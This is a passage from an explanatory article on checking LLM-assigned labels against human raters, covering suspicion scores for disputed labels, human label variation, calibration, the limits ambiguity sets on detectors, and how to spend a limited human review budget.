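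Model size doesn't explain the differences. The two largest embedding models, sentence-t5-large and instructor-large, were among the weaker ones, and sentence-t5-base did about as well as sentence-t5-large, which is three times its size. Ehara suggests that ModernBERT did well because the experiment used it as its designers intended, for general purposes. Alternatively, models trained to place paraphrases close together may lose some of the information that separates an easy wording from a hard one. DeBERTa, another general-purpose model, was above the median PR-AUC in every case, which fits this explanation. But so were LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large-instruct, which were both trained to match sentences by meaning.

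### The direction that ranked labels backwards

Ehara also tested exactw, the direction meant to use all the levels. The tables include its results only for ModernBERT, and they are worse than chance every time.

| LLM and rater | exactw | exactw, list reversed | most2 | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater A | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0.606 | 0.561 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, Rater B | 0.427 | 0.573 | 0.547 | 0.558 |
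| Qwen3, Rater A | 0.482 | 0.518 | 0.593 | 0.567 |
| Qwen3, Rater B | 0.424 | 0.576 | 0.537 | 0.539 |

All figures are ROC-AUCs. Against Rater B, the exactw list scored 0.424. Reversing it would have raised this to 0.576, which is better than either of the other two methods at finding disputed labels. Nobody could have known to reverse the list without the human ratings, so this isn't a usable method, but it is an important clue about what the scores measure.

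Three of the four results are about 13 standard errors below 0.5, so exactw carried information about disputes but had the wrong sign. Ehara attributes this to the levels with very few sentences, but a distorted direction would normally give a weak ranking, near 0.5.

Class sizes could make the direction run the wrong way. Summed over all pairs of GPT-OSS-120B's levels, the incorrect formula printed for exactw gives the three easier levels nearly five times the total weight of the three harder ones. The resulting direction mostly reflects how typical a sentence is of the whole collection. If short, simple sentences are less typical than long ones, they land at the "hard" end, which reverses the whole list.

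The levels themselves are another possible explanation. Typical scores differ by level, so each of these lists partly sorts the sentences by level. If teachers dispute some levels more than others, a list can do better or worse than chance without detecting any sentences that don't fit their labels. This could also explain some of most2's success.

### Controls the experiment lacks

A baseline that used only the LLM's labels would show how much of the result comes from the levels. Suppose an LLM uses three levels equally often, and a teacher disputes 65% of the labels at one level, 50% at another and 40% at the third. Ranking the sentences by level in that order, without reading them, gives an ROC-AUC of 0.61 and a PR-AUC of 0.59. The base rate in this example is 0.52, the same as for GPT-OSS-120B and Rater A, where ModernBERT had an ROC-AUC of 0.606 and a PR-AUC of 0.652. With these invented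 rates, the levels alone could produce all of ModernBERT's ROC-AUC, though not its PR-AUC. The real rates probably differ by level too, since GPT-OSS-120B rated 33% of the sentences A2, while A2 makes up only about 19% of the teachers' labels in the part of the corpus that Ehara probably used.

Sentence length is an equally simple control. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (Grossman and Chen, 2026) combined LLM ratings with old readability formulas, which use counts such as words per sentence and number of long words. The combination beat the LLM alone on 11 of 14 data sets, so LLM ratings seem to miss information that simple counts provide. In CEFR-SP, average length rises from 7.7 words at A1 to 10.9 at A2, 15.2 at B1 and 18.0 at B2, and then hardly changes. *Profiling English sentences based on CEFR levels* likewise finds no significant difference in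 length between B2 and C1, or between C1 and C2. But GPT-OSS-120B put 95% of its labels between A2 and B2, where length is informative. An 18-word sentence that it rated A2 is suspect on length alone, and an embedding may be detecting little more than length.

The source of a sentence could matter in a similar way. *ReadMe++* (2023) lists two agreement measures for CEFR-SP, and on both, the teachers agreed more on the Wikipedia sentences (0.66 and 0.73) than on those from SCoRE (0.44 and 0.66). Embeddings can probably distinguish encyclopedia text from textbook text very easily. If the dispute rate for an LLM's labels differs between the two sources, a score could improve because the embeddings identify the source. Separate results for each source would reveal this effect.

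The log-probability may also be a weak choice among the LLM's own signals. Ehara doesn't report renormalising it over the six levels, which helped in Xie and colleagues' tests. Ehara also doesn't say whether GPT-OSS-120B, a model built to reason before it answers, reasoned before giving these labels. If it did, the label's probability would be much less informative. The comparison also omits entropy over the six levels and the gap between the written level and the average level weighted by the LLM's probabilities. Grossman and Chen used this kind of weighted average as their readability rating instead of the written number. Together with a prompt that used the human raters' own scale where one was available, it improved on earlier prompting for 13 of the 14 data sets.

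Unlike repeated runs, comparing the two LLMs' labels would have required no more calls, because both had already rated all 10,004 sentences. Their label counts show that they disagreed on at least 1,720 sentences, since GPT-OSS-120B used A2 about that many more times than Qwen3 did. That is more than three times as many as a publisher with 500 checks could review, so the comparison would have been a serious alternative to the embedding method for choosing which sentences to check first.

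The last omission is a neighbour vote, the simpler of the two embedding checks. Arase and colleagues tried something similar, predicting each sentence's level from the human labels of its six nearest neighbours, using BERT embeddings without further training. F1 was 75% for A2, 82% for B1 and 66% for B2, but under 10% for A1, C1 and C2. Ordinary embeddings therefore reflect difficulty in the middle of the scale, at least when either teacher's label counts as correct. It is still unknown whether a single direction captures difficulty better than a vote, or whether combining an embedding score with the log-probability would work better than using either alone. The combination seems likely to help because the two are computed so differently.

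### Outside English sentences

Ehara describes English sentence difficulty as a favourable case for the method. In science and mathematics, a general embedding could place two problems close together because they share vocabulary, even when a common misconception or a diagram beside the text makes one far harder. Ehara suggests replacing the embedding with a representation that includes prerequisites or worked solutions. He also says each subject would need a difficulty scale on which people agree reasonably well.

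Token probabilities may carry over to other subjects better than embeddings do. In *Estimating Item Difficulty with Large Language Models as Experts*, Kolesnikova, Fedyanin and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs judge the difficulty of primary-school mathematics items, 60 in each of six domains such as addition and text problems. The judgments had moderate to strong correlations with difficulty estimated from thousands of pupils' answers. Asking which of two items was harder generally worked better than rating items one at a time. But one-at-a-time ratings also did well when the researchers used the token probabilities and put example items of known difficulty in the prompt. The experiment did not test whether low probabilities identify bad ratings, but it shows that the probabilities contain information about difficulty in a subject where a text embedding may contain little.

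Nobody seems to have published a replication of Ehara's experiment, or a test with newer LLMs, by early December 2026. The two judges were among the largest models that Ehara could run on a single graphics processor in February. Results may differ for other models even on the same sentences, because the embedding score depends on how often an LLM uses each level, which varied widely between these two. For the same reason, scores aren't directly comparable between LLMs, although Ehara lists comparability as one of the method's advantages. A replication could take little work because the teachers' ratings already exist. Choosing the embedding model and the direction on half of the sentences and testing them on the other half would remove the selection problem.

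## What does a disagreement with a human rater mean?

The two teachers in Ehara's CEFR experiment often disagreed with the LLMs' ratings, but they disagreed with each other about as often, so the LLMs can't be at fault every time. A rater may dispute a label because the LLM is wrong, the rater is wrong, or the item is ambiguous, meaning that competent raters would disagree on its label. ROC-AUC and precision at k don't distinguish between these causes.

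### An example of each cause

An LLM is clearly wrong when it breaks a written rule that settles the case. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), an LLM judge graded the fields of machine-written references, and a person graded 521 of the same fields. The guidelines count an entry type related to the correct one as a partial match, but only the person applied this rule. The LLM also failed to give partial credit when one identifier pointed to a preprint and the other to the published version of the same work. These two differences account for 66 of the 102 disagreements.

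Sometimes the human label is wrong. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four LLMs with four prompts each to recheck whether short texts were consistent with a source passage. One passage described Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, and the original annotators had marked the text "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with it. The LLMs together gave "consistent" a probability of 0.98, and two experts agreed with them.

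*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of an ambiguous item from ChaosNLI, a data set in which 100 people labelled each item. The task is natural language inference, deciding whether a statement is correct given a context (entailment), incorrect (contradiction) or neither (neutral). The context is "An elderly woman crafts a design on a loom" and the statement is "The woman is sewing." Entailment got 35 votes, neutral 31 and contradiction 34. Whichever label an LLM chooses, about two thirds of raters will dispute it.

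How often each cause occurs depends on the task. Nahum and colleagues had experts examine the items on which the LLMs and the original labels differed, in samples of 160 from each of four data sets:

| Task | LLMs differed from the original label | Original label was wrong | Share of the differences in which the original label was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| Dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
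| Fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| Paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

When the LLMs' confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of their disagreements with the original labels were due to mistakes in the original labels. A suspicion score based on token probabilities would put these LLM labels near the bottom of the review list, even though the original annotator disputes them. The score would therefore miss these disputes, but a reviewer who skipped the labels would usually have lost nothing. The experts were two of the paper's authors, who gave the same answer on only about three quarters of the items before discussing them, so some items were probably ambiguous.

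Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, found opposite patterns on two benchmarks. A team member re-judged 163 items on which Jev (the model that returns label probabilities instead of text) or GPT-6 Astra had disagreed with the benchmark's label, without seeing the labels or the models' answers. On HaluEval, where a judge checks an answer against supplied evidence, both models had disagreed with the label on 26 items, and the evidence didn't support the label on 24 of them. Correcting the labels cut Jev's errors on 240 answers from 30 to 10, and GPT-6 Astra's from 32 to 4.

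JudgeBench asks which of two answers is better on problems in areas such as mathematics, logic and code. GPT-6 Astra and Jev disagreed on 69 of its items. The team member agreed with GPT-6 Astra on 57 and with Jev on one, and could not decide on the other 11. So when Jev disagreed with the benchmark, the label was usually wrong on the first task, but Jev was usually wrong on JudgeBench.

### Human label variation

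*The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators. Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views can't all be right. Variation can come from an ambiguous item, an unsure annotator, a real difference of opinion, or a question with several correct answers. Slips of attention count as errors, not variation. Plank cites a study of natural language inference that found plausible variation in at least 20% of its data.

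Most projects still reduce several human labels to a majority vote, and some drop the items people disagree on. Plank asks researchers to publish every annotator's labels, at least for part of the data, because a majority label hides whether the vote was 100 to 0 or 51 to 49.

Error and variation can occur in the same data. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) presents a procedure for separating them. Four annotators labelled 500 items from ChaosNLI and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counts as an error if none of the annotators who chose it still accepts their own explanation.

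By this rule, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors, or about 15%. After the errors were removed, the items still had an average of 1.5 valid labels each. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so mistakes explained only part of the disagreement. The items in ChaosNLI were chosen because earlier annotators had disagreed on them, so both error and variation are probably more common there than in ordinary data.

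For one item, the choice of rule determines whether a label counts as an error. The context gives a newspaper's price for preprints, which "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the statement is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose entailment, apparently misreading cents as dollars, and later rejected their own explanation. Two chose neutral because the context gives no maximum price, and all four annotators accepted this reasoning. The fourth chose contradiction and later rejected their own explanation, but two of the other annotators judged it valid. Contradiction is therefore an error if the rule relies on the annotator's own second judgment, but a legitimate reading if it relies on the other annotators.

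Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether automatic scores could rank the errors first. GPT-4, which saw the explanations, had an average precision of 0.313, compared with 0.147 for random ranking. Of the 100 labels it ranked as most suspect, 46 were errors. Nearly all the rest were valid, but on items that allowed more than one label. So GPT-4 was good at finding items with some kind of problem, but much worse at telling a mistake from a second acceptable answer.

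*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) compares two definitions of error using the same annotations. The first assumes one shared truth, so a label is wrong when it differs from the consensus. By that definition, the odds of an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items (roughly 35% of labels were wrong, against 6% on other items). The second assumes that each annotator has their own truth, so a label is wrong only when that annotator later rejects it. Errors were then slightly less common on ambiguous items, with odds 0.68 times as high. The first result is partly circular because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguous items from the annotations themselves. Even so, the comparison shows that most of the extra "errors" on ambiguous items were labels that the annotators who gave them still considered right.

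### Why calibration to a majority label fails

Calibration studies often count a label as correct if it matches the majority of human raters. Baan and colleagues show that this definition penalises a model for predicting human disagreement accurately.

If 60% of raters choose entailment and 40% choose neutral, an oracle that outputs the share of people who would choose each label gives entailment a probability of 0.60. The oracle's top label always matches the majority label, so its accuracy is 1. But its average confidence is below 1 whenever people disagree, so it counts as underconfident when measured by calibration error. To reach a calibration error of zero, it would have to give the majority label a probability of 1 even on items that divide people.

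On one part of ChaosNLI, the oracle had an expected calibration error of 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary small language model, had an error of 0.14, even though its accuracy was only 0.74. Temperature scaling, which flattens or sharpens a model's probabilities using a single factor, reduced RoBERTa's error to 0.03.

Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities with the human label shares for each item:

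distance = ½ × Σ |model's probability for a label − share of people who chose it|.

The distance is 0 when the model's label distribution matches the human one exactly, as the oracle's does, and 1 when the two don't overlap. Temperature scaling lowered RoBERTa's average distance only from 0.26 to 0.22. It improved the worst predictions but also reduced the number of items on which the model matched people almost perfectly. Measuring this distance requires many human labels per item, which few data sets have.

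How often disagreement occurs also depends on whether labels are compared with the majority or with an individual rater. The oracle always agrees with the majority, but its accuracy of 1 and calibration error of 0.25 imply an average confidence of 0.75, so a randomly chosen rater would dispute a quarter of its labels. A project that validates its LLM against majority labels can therefore find almost no disagreement even when individual raters would reject many of the labels.

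### The highest score that ambiguity allows

Ambiguity also limits how well any suspicion score can predict which labels a single rater will dispute. Suppose an LLM has labelled 1,000 items. Raters accept its label with probability 0.9 on 500 clear items and 0.5 on 500 ambiguous ones. One rater then checks all 1,000.

| | Disputed | Undisputed |
|---|---|---|
| Clear items | 50 | 450 |
| Ambiguous items | 250 | 250 |
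| Total | 300 | 700 |

The best possible detector knows these probabilities. It gives every ambiguous item a higher suspicion score than every clear one, but it can't tell which of the ambiguous items this rater will dispute. Of the 300 × 700 = 210,000 pairs of a disputed and an undisputed item, 250 × 450 = 112,500 are in the right order and 85,000 are tied. Counting each tie as half correct gives

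ROC-AUC = (112,500 + 42,500) / 210,000 = 0.74.

Precision at k can't be expected to exceed 0.50, and average precision reaches only 0.47, against a base rate of 0.30.

The same calculation works for any set of items. Let rᵢ be the probability that a rater disputes the LLM's label on item i, π the average of these probabilities (the base rate), and Δ the average absolute difference in r between two randomly drawn items. The highest ROC-AUC that a detector can be expected to reach is

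maximum ROC-AUC = ½ + Δ / (4 × π × (1 − π)).

In the example, Δ is 0.2 and π is 0.3, which again gives 0.74. If raters were equally likely to dispute every label, Δ would be 0 and no detector could do better than chance. The maximum is 1 only if raters are certain to dispute some labels and certain to accept the rest.

In the CEFR results, ModernBERT's ROC-AUC of 0.606 for GPT-OSS-120B and Rater A may be closer to the best possible result than a comparison with a perfect score of 1 suggests. If the probability of a dispute varied evenly from 0.22 to 0.82 across the sentences, which fits the estimated base rate of 0.52, the highest possible ROC-AUC would be 0.70. ModernBERT would then have covered about half the distance from chance to that maximum. This range is invented, and one rating from each of two teachers isn't enough to estimate the real one. Without such an estimate, a low ROC-AUC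 can mean either a weak score or unpredictable raters.

The limit applies only to detectors that have no information about the particular rater, which includes any suspicion score that uses no human labels. A model trained on one rater's past labels could exceed the limit by learning that rater's habits, such as being strict about long sentences.

With several raters per item, a project can tell ambiguous items from clear ones. In the example, an ambiguous item draws more disputes than a clear one in 70% of pairs with one rater, 86% with three, and 98% with ten, counting ties as half. The project can also check whether the suspicion score rises with the share of raters who dispute the label, and use those shares to estimate the maximum.

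Taking a majority vote of the raters helps less. The highest possible ROC-AUC rises from 0.74 to 0.80 with three raters and stays below 0.84 however many there are, because the majority on an evenly split item is still decided by chance. This is another reason to keep the individual labels.

Even a second human rater is poor at predicting which labels the first will dispute. In the example, using the second rater's disputes to predict the first's gives a ROC-AUC of about 0.60. A suspicion score could therefore beat a second rater at this task and still be far from perfect.

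### Ambiguity and ignorance

An LLM may be unsure about a label because it expects people to disagree or because it doesn't know what people would say. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) calls the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. Collecting more labels reduces only epistemic uncertainty. One more label is informative when nobody has labelled the item, but it hardly changes the estimate when 100 people have already split 50 to 50.

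Lail models both with a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of shares that add up to 1. The LLM judge first predicts what share of the rater pool would choose each label. The model treats this prediction as if it were a certain number of human labels, called the trust, and adds the real labels collected so far:

α = λ × q + c,

where q is the list of predicted shares, λ is the trust and c counts the human labels of each kind. Suppose the judge predicts shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its trust is worth five labels. This gives 3, 1.5 and 0.5. If two experts then both choose the second label, the list becomes 3, 3.5 and 0.5. Dividing by the total of 7 gives new estimated shares of 0.43, 0.50 and 0.07.

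A regression fitted to the labels already collected sets how much to trust the judge's prediction for each item. Its features include the judge's stated confidence and how close the text is to labelled items in an embedding space. The regression does not change the prediction.

If m is the list of estimated shares and p the true, unknown one, the total uncertainty splits exactly into two parts:

H(m) = E[H(p)] + I.

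H is entropy, E[H(p)] is the disagreement one expects in the pool, and I is how much one further label would be expected to reveal about p. Two items with two possible labels show the difference:

| Estimated shares | Evidence | Total entropy | Expected disagreement | Ignorance (I) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | worth 2 labels | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | worth 100 labels | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

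Ranking by total entropy puts the two items level, although a further label is almost 40 times as informative for the first.

Lail first tested the split on 500 simulated three-sided dice, whose true odds were known. The rolls of a fair die vary even when its odds are known, so they stand in for raters who disagree. GPT-5.6 Terra predicted the results of 100 rolls of each die from a description of it, and the model then received up to ten actual rolls. The ignorance estimate had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the true error of the prediction and only 0.08 with the true spread of the rolls. The disagreement estimate had a correlation of 0.45 with the spread and −0.12 with the error.

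The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its error, which Lail measures by adding up the absolute differences between predicted and true shares (0 is exact and 2 is the maximum):

| What the description revealed | Mean error | Mean stated confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
| The direction of the bias | 0.34 or 0.41 | 59.1 |
| Strong information | 0.007 | 14.8 |

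Lail reports two different errors for the third row, but neither changes the pattern. The judge was most confident when it had no information and not at all confident after a weak hint. Across individual dice, higher confidence went with slightly larger errors (a correlation of 0.22). The ignorance estimate had an advantage here because the regression was given the kind of description each die had. Real texts don't come with such a label, and plain entropy already had a correlation of 0.57 with the error.

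The second test used 3,113 ChaosNLI items. Each had between 0 and 10 human labels to start with, and each rule chose 10% of the items to send for more. Lail then measured how much the new labels reduced the total error, using the same differences in shares:

| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Highest entropy of the judge's prediction | 8.2 |
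| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error than ranking by entropy, which did no better than random. The difference was 6.8 units, with a 95% interval from 1.7 to 11.9. However, choosing the items with the fewest labels did about as well. The regression weighted nearly every prediction the same, as equivalent to about five labels, so the ignorance ranking mostly followed the label counts. Lail had also planned to judge the method by a related score. Ranking by that score removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over entropy could have been chance.

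The test supports the distinction between ambiguity and ignorance more than it supports the method. A project with no human labels can't fit the trust values, and all its items have the same label count. The two rankings also have different aims. Entropy failed at choosing items where new labels would improve the estimate of the pool, but a single rater is likely to dispute the LLM's label on an item where the pool is evenly split. Removing ambiguity from a detector's score would make it worse at predicting disputes, even if it became better at finding the LLM's mistakes.

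### A blind comparison of human and LLM labels

An expert who sees both labels without knowing who assigned them can help show which side is at fault. Liu and colleagues had an education researcher with teaching experience compare pairs of code sets in this way, each pair for the same teacher's message. The LLMs had looked worse than the human coders when judged by agreement alone. But in the 515 human–LLM pairs with a stated preference, the researcher chose the human codes 265 times (51.5%, 95% interval 47.0% to 55.9%) and the LLM codes 250 times (48.5%).

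The result was even overall but varied by model. The expert preferred Claude Opus 4.8 to the human coders in 58.8% of pairs and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 57.8%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.3% and GPT-4o in 39.8%. A different choice of LLMs would therefore have changed the overall figure.

The cause of the disputes also varied by code. When a code appeared in only one of the two sets, Liu and colleagues counted how often the expert preferred the set that contained it. For "Tiered Scaffolding", which means adapting support to pupils' levels, the expert did so 86% of the time when a human had assigned the code and 27% when an LLM had, so the LLMs apparently used it too freely. For "ELA Skills Development" (English language arts), the figures were 30% for humans and 61% for LLMs. The human coders agreed with one another fairly well on that code, but they seem to have shared a narrow reading of it, which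 their agreement rate could not reveal.

These results come from one expert and one codebook. Another expert might have sided with the human coders' narrower reading, and nobody measured how consistent this expert's judgments were. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested pairs, so the percentages for individual codes are imprecise. The expert's preference for one set of codes also doesn't establish that the set is right. Still, the comparison shows that low agreement with human coders is weak evidence of bad labels when the coders often disagree with each other.

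### When the human standard defines the task

In some projects, agreement with a chosen human standard is the right target. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive annotation, which records what different people believe, from prescriptive annotation, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in the guidelines. A social media company that enforces a hate speech policy needs prescriptive annotation. Its moderators may disagree about what is hateful, but their labels should follow the policy. A dispute then means that somebody misapplied the policy or that the policy has a gap.

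Röttger and colleagues tested how far guidelines can produce agreement. They divided 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 tweets as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria for hate speech, with a short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

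(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters.) Much of what looks like ambiguity can therefore come from missing instructions, as the codebook revision by Nakamura and colleagues also suggests. A short definition was not enough. Detailed guidelines also raise the limit on how well a suspicion score can predict disputes, because they make raters more predictable.

High agreement shows that people applied the same rule, but the rule may still be a bad one. Röttger and colleagues warn that writing one belief into the guidelines can exclude minority views, and that no guidelines cover every case. But people can criticize a rule once it is written down, which they can't do with an unstated habit shared by three coders.

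The meaning of a dispute therefore depends on whether the labels are meant to follow a policy or record how readers react, and a project should decide this before it measures anything. If a policy defines the labels, the reference rater should be someone who knows the policy well, and every dispute is worth resolving. If the aim is to record readers' reactions, each rater's label is only one sample from many, and an LLM that disagrees with it may still describe readers accurately. CEFR ratings fall between the two, because the framework describes each level in writing but even experienced teachers often apply the descriptions differently to the same sentence. A publisher can treat one teacher's disputes as errors if it wants its levels to match that teacher's judgment, but it needs ratings from more than one teacher if it wants levels that most teachers would accept.

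## How should a limited review budget be spent?

Suppose an LLM has labelled 10,000 items, and a human rater would dispute 2,000 of the labels. The rater has time to check 1,000 labels and replaces each one they dispute. A random thousand contains about 200 disputed labels, so 1,800 remain among the 9,000 unchecked ones, which is still 20%. If a suspicion score picks the thousand with a precision of 0.5, the rater finds 500, and 16.7% of the unchecked labels remain disputed. In general,

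share still disputed = (base rate − budget share × precision) / (1 − budget share),

where the budget share is the fraction of all labels that the rater checks.

| Precision at 1,000 | Disputed labels found | Unchecked labels still disputed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (random) | 200 | 20.0% |
| 0.33 | 330 | 18.6% |
| 0.50 | 500 | 16.7% |
| 1.00 (perfect) | 1,000 | 11.1% |

If the scores of disputed and undisputed labels follow two bell curves of equal width, a precision of 0.50 requires a ROC-AUC of about 0.73. ModernBERT's best ROC-AUC on the CEFR ratings, 0.61, would give a precision of about 0.33.

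Precision at 20 is a poor guide to how many disputed labels a larger review will find. If a score ranks disputed labels in all of the first 20 places but is no better than chance after that, reviewers will find about 214 in the first 1,000. They would find 500 with a score that has only ten in its top 20 but keeps a precision of 0.5 down to rank 1,000.

### Why the flagged labels can't give the error rate

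The rater in the example disputed half of the labels that the score selected, but only a fifth of all the labels are disputed. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same gap in a production system that the online retailer Wayfair uses to decide which judgments about product images to send to people. The cheaper of its two LLM settings was right on 39.7% of the images that went to reviewers and on 68.0% of all the test images. Anyone who looked only at the reviewed images would put that setting's error rate at 60% instead of 32%.

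The project could fix this by checking the 800 most suspect labels and using its other 200 checks on a random audit sample of the remaining 9,200. Each audited label then represents 46 labels (9,200 / 200). If the rater disputes 400 of the top 800 and 35 of the audited 200, the estimated total is 400 + 35 × 46 = 2,010, or 20.1% of all labels, with a 95% interval from about 15% to 25%. The drawback is that the rater finds 435 disputed labels instead of 500.

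Weighting works when every label has a known, non-zero chance of being checked. If the project checks only the top 1,000, the other 9,000 labels have no chance of being checked, and weighting can't correct for leaving them out.

### Choosing labels by chance, guided by confidence

In *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?*, Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues (2024) give each text its own probability of being sent to a human rater. Their method, Confidence-Driven Inference, is for projects that need a statistic, such as the share of news articles that lean left, more than a clean set of labels.

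The LLM labels every text, then gives its confidence in response to a second prompt. People label an initial batch, and a small model trained on those labels predicts the LLM's squared error from its confidence. For yes-or-no labels coded 1 and 0, the predicted squared error is the chance that a person disagrees with the LLM. Each text's selection probability is proportional to the square root of its predicted error, scaled so that the probabilities add up to the budget. A text with a 40% chance of disagreement is therefore twice as likely to be selected for human review as one with a 10% chance. The error model is updated after every 50 or 100 new human labels.

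Let Lᵢ be the LLM's label, Hᵢ the human label, pᵢ the selection probability, and Rᵢ = 1 if a person labelled text i and 0 otherwise. The estimated average is

estimate = (1/N) × Σ [λLᵢ + (Hᵢ − λLᵢ) × Rᵢ / pᵢ].

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the LLM's labels count. Suppose λ = 1 and the LLM labels a text 1 that a person would label 0. If the text has a 0.25 probability of being selected for human labelling, it contributes 1 + (0 − 1) / 0.25 = −3 when selected and 1 otherwise. Its average contribution is 0.25 × (−3) + 0.75 × 1 = 0, which is the human label. The estimate is therefore right on average however bad the LLM is, though bad LLM labels make it less precise. Choosing λ to minimise the expected error limits this loss of precision, since λ = 0 ignores the LLM.

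Gligorić and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o and 500 human labels per task. In the table, a gain of 30% means the estimate was as accurate as one from 650 human labels without an LLM. The last column shows how often a nominal 90% confidence interval based on the LLM's labels alone contained the right value.

| Quantity estimated | Gain, confidence-driven | Gain, random selection | Coverage, LLM labels alone |
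|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of hedging on perceived politeness | 30% | −17% | 52% |
| Effect of "we" and similar words on politeness | 319% | −8% | 69% |
| Link between affirming words and stance on global warming | 103% | 14% | 0% |
| Share of left-leaning news texts | 30% | 21% | 2% |
| Share of right-leaning news texts | 64% | 61% | 90% |

In the global warming data set, using the LLM's labels alone gave the wrong direction for the link, even though the LLM agreed with the human labels more closely there (kappa 0.57) than in the other two data sets.

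The comparison with random selection makes the confidence scores look somewhat more useful than they are. The random version fixed λ at 1, so it had no protection against bad LLM labels, which probably explains its two negative gains. For right-leaning texts, choosing by confidence added almost nothing. If the stated confidence is misleading, the selection can be worse than random. The method also assumes that the texts are independent draws from the population of interest, and that the researcher can get a human label for any text selected.

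### Keeping the full label probabilities

The formula above uses the LLM's single label, but a full set of probabilities can take its place. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, tested whether that helps in regressions, for instance of hate speech on the platform where a comment appeared. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to write out a probability for each category. For text i and category k, the regression then uses

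outcome = gᵢₖ + (Rᵢ / pᵢ) × (Yᵢₖ − gᵢₖ),

where gᵢₖ is the LLM's prediction and Yᵢₖ is 1 if the human label is k. The prediction can be the stated probability (0.7, say) or just 1 for the top category and 0 for the rest.

With this correction, using the LLM's probabilities instead of single labels lowered the error of the regression coefficients by 3.4% to 20.8% across all nine combinations of model and data set. The reduction was only 0.6% to 4.1% when a small model first learned from the human labels how to adjust the predictions. At the smaller budgets tested, using probabilities reduced the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy by 6% to 12% on news sentences, 7% to 11% on protest reports, and 0% to 6% on hate speech. These savings are modest, but they require only a longer answer from the LLM.

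Without any human correction, probabilities did better in only five of the nine combinations. Correction can also increase error. On the protest reports, uncorrected regressions had errors of 3.4 to 4.1 percentage points, while those with the learned correction and 450 human labels had errors of 4.1 to 4.4. Correction removes the LLM's bias but adds sampling noise, and here the bias happened to be small, which a project can't know without human labels.

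### When a text has no single right label

These estimators treat the human label as the truth. When some texts support either label, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting ambiguity-aware bounds. For a yes-or-no label, they compute the share of positive texts twice, counting every ambiguous text first as negative and then as positive. If 1,500 of 10,000 texts are ambiguous and 2,500 of the clear ones are positive, the true share lies between 25% and 40%. The distance between the bounds equals the share of ambiguous texts, which is 15% here.

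Nobody has to read all 10,000 texts to find the ambiguous ones. Disagreement among several LLMs supplies a first guess, Âᵢ, for every text. A person then judges the ambiguity of a random subset, Aᵢ, and the guess becomes

adjusted value = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / s) × (Aᵢ − Âᵢ),

where Sᵢ marks the texts in the subset and s is the chance of being in it. With a 5% subset, an ambiguous text that the models all agreed on counts as 20, because it stands for 20 texts. This is the same correction as before, applied to ambiguity instead of labels.

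The basic version assumes that the labels on clear texts are correct. Missing an ambiguous text can make the bounds too narrow, while calling a clear text ambiguous only widens them, so Nakamura and colleagues advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever a second label is defensible. The bounds can get very wide, however. If every text that split their three coders counted as ambiguous, the width would be 19 percentage points in their more reliable tasks and 37 in the others.

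### Thresholds that come with a guarantee

A team may want a guarantee about the labels that nobody reviews, for example that people would dispute at most 10% of them. Several methods provide one by using a set of human-labeled items, called a calibration sample, to set the review threshold.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) starts from the strictest confidence threshold and lowers it step by step. At each step it counts the disputes among the accepted calibration items and computes an upper confidence bound on the true dispute rate. It keeps the last threshold at which the bound is still below the chosen limit. With a limit of 10% and a 10% risk of failure, 100 accepted items may include at most five disputes, because a true rate above 10% could too easily produce only six. Labels below the threshold go to a stronger LLM with its own threshold, and items that no model judges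 confidently enough get no verdict.

Including a margin in the threshold met the agreement target far more often and accepted only slightly fewer items. On pairs of summaries, with a target of 90% agreement with the human majority, the method accepted 55.7% of the items and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. The comparison had no margin and set GPT-4-turbo's threshold wherever the calibration sample showed under 10% disagreement. It accepted 57.7% of the items but met the target in only 47.5% of the splits.

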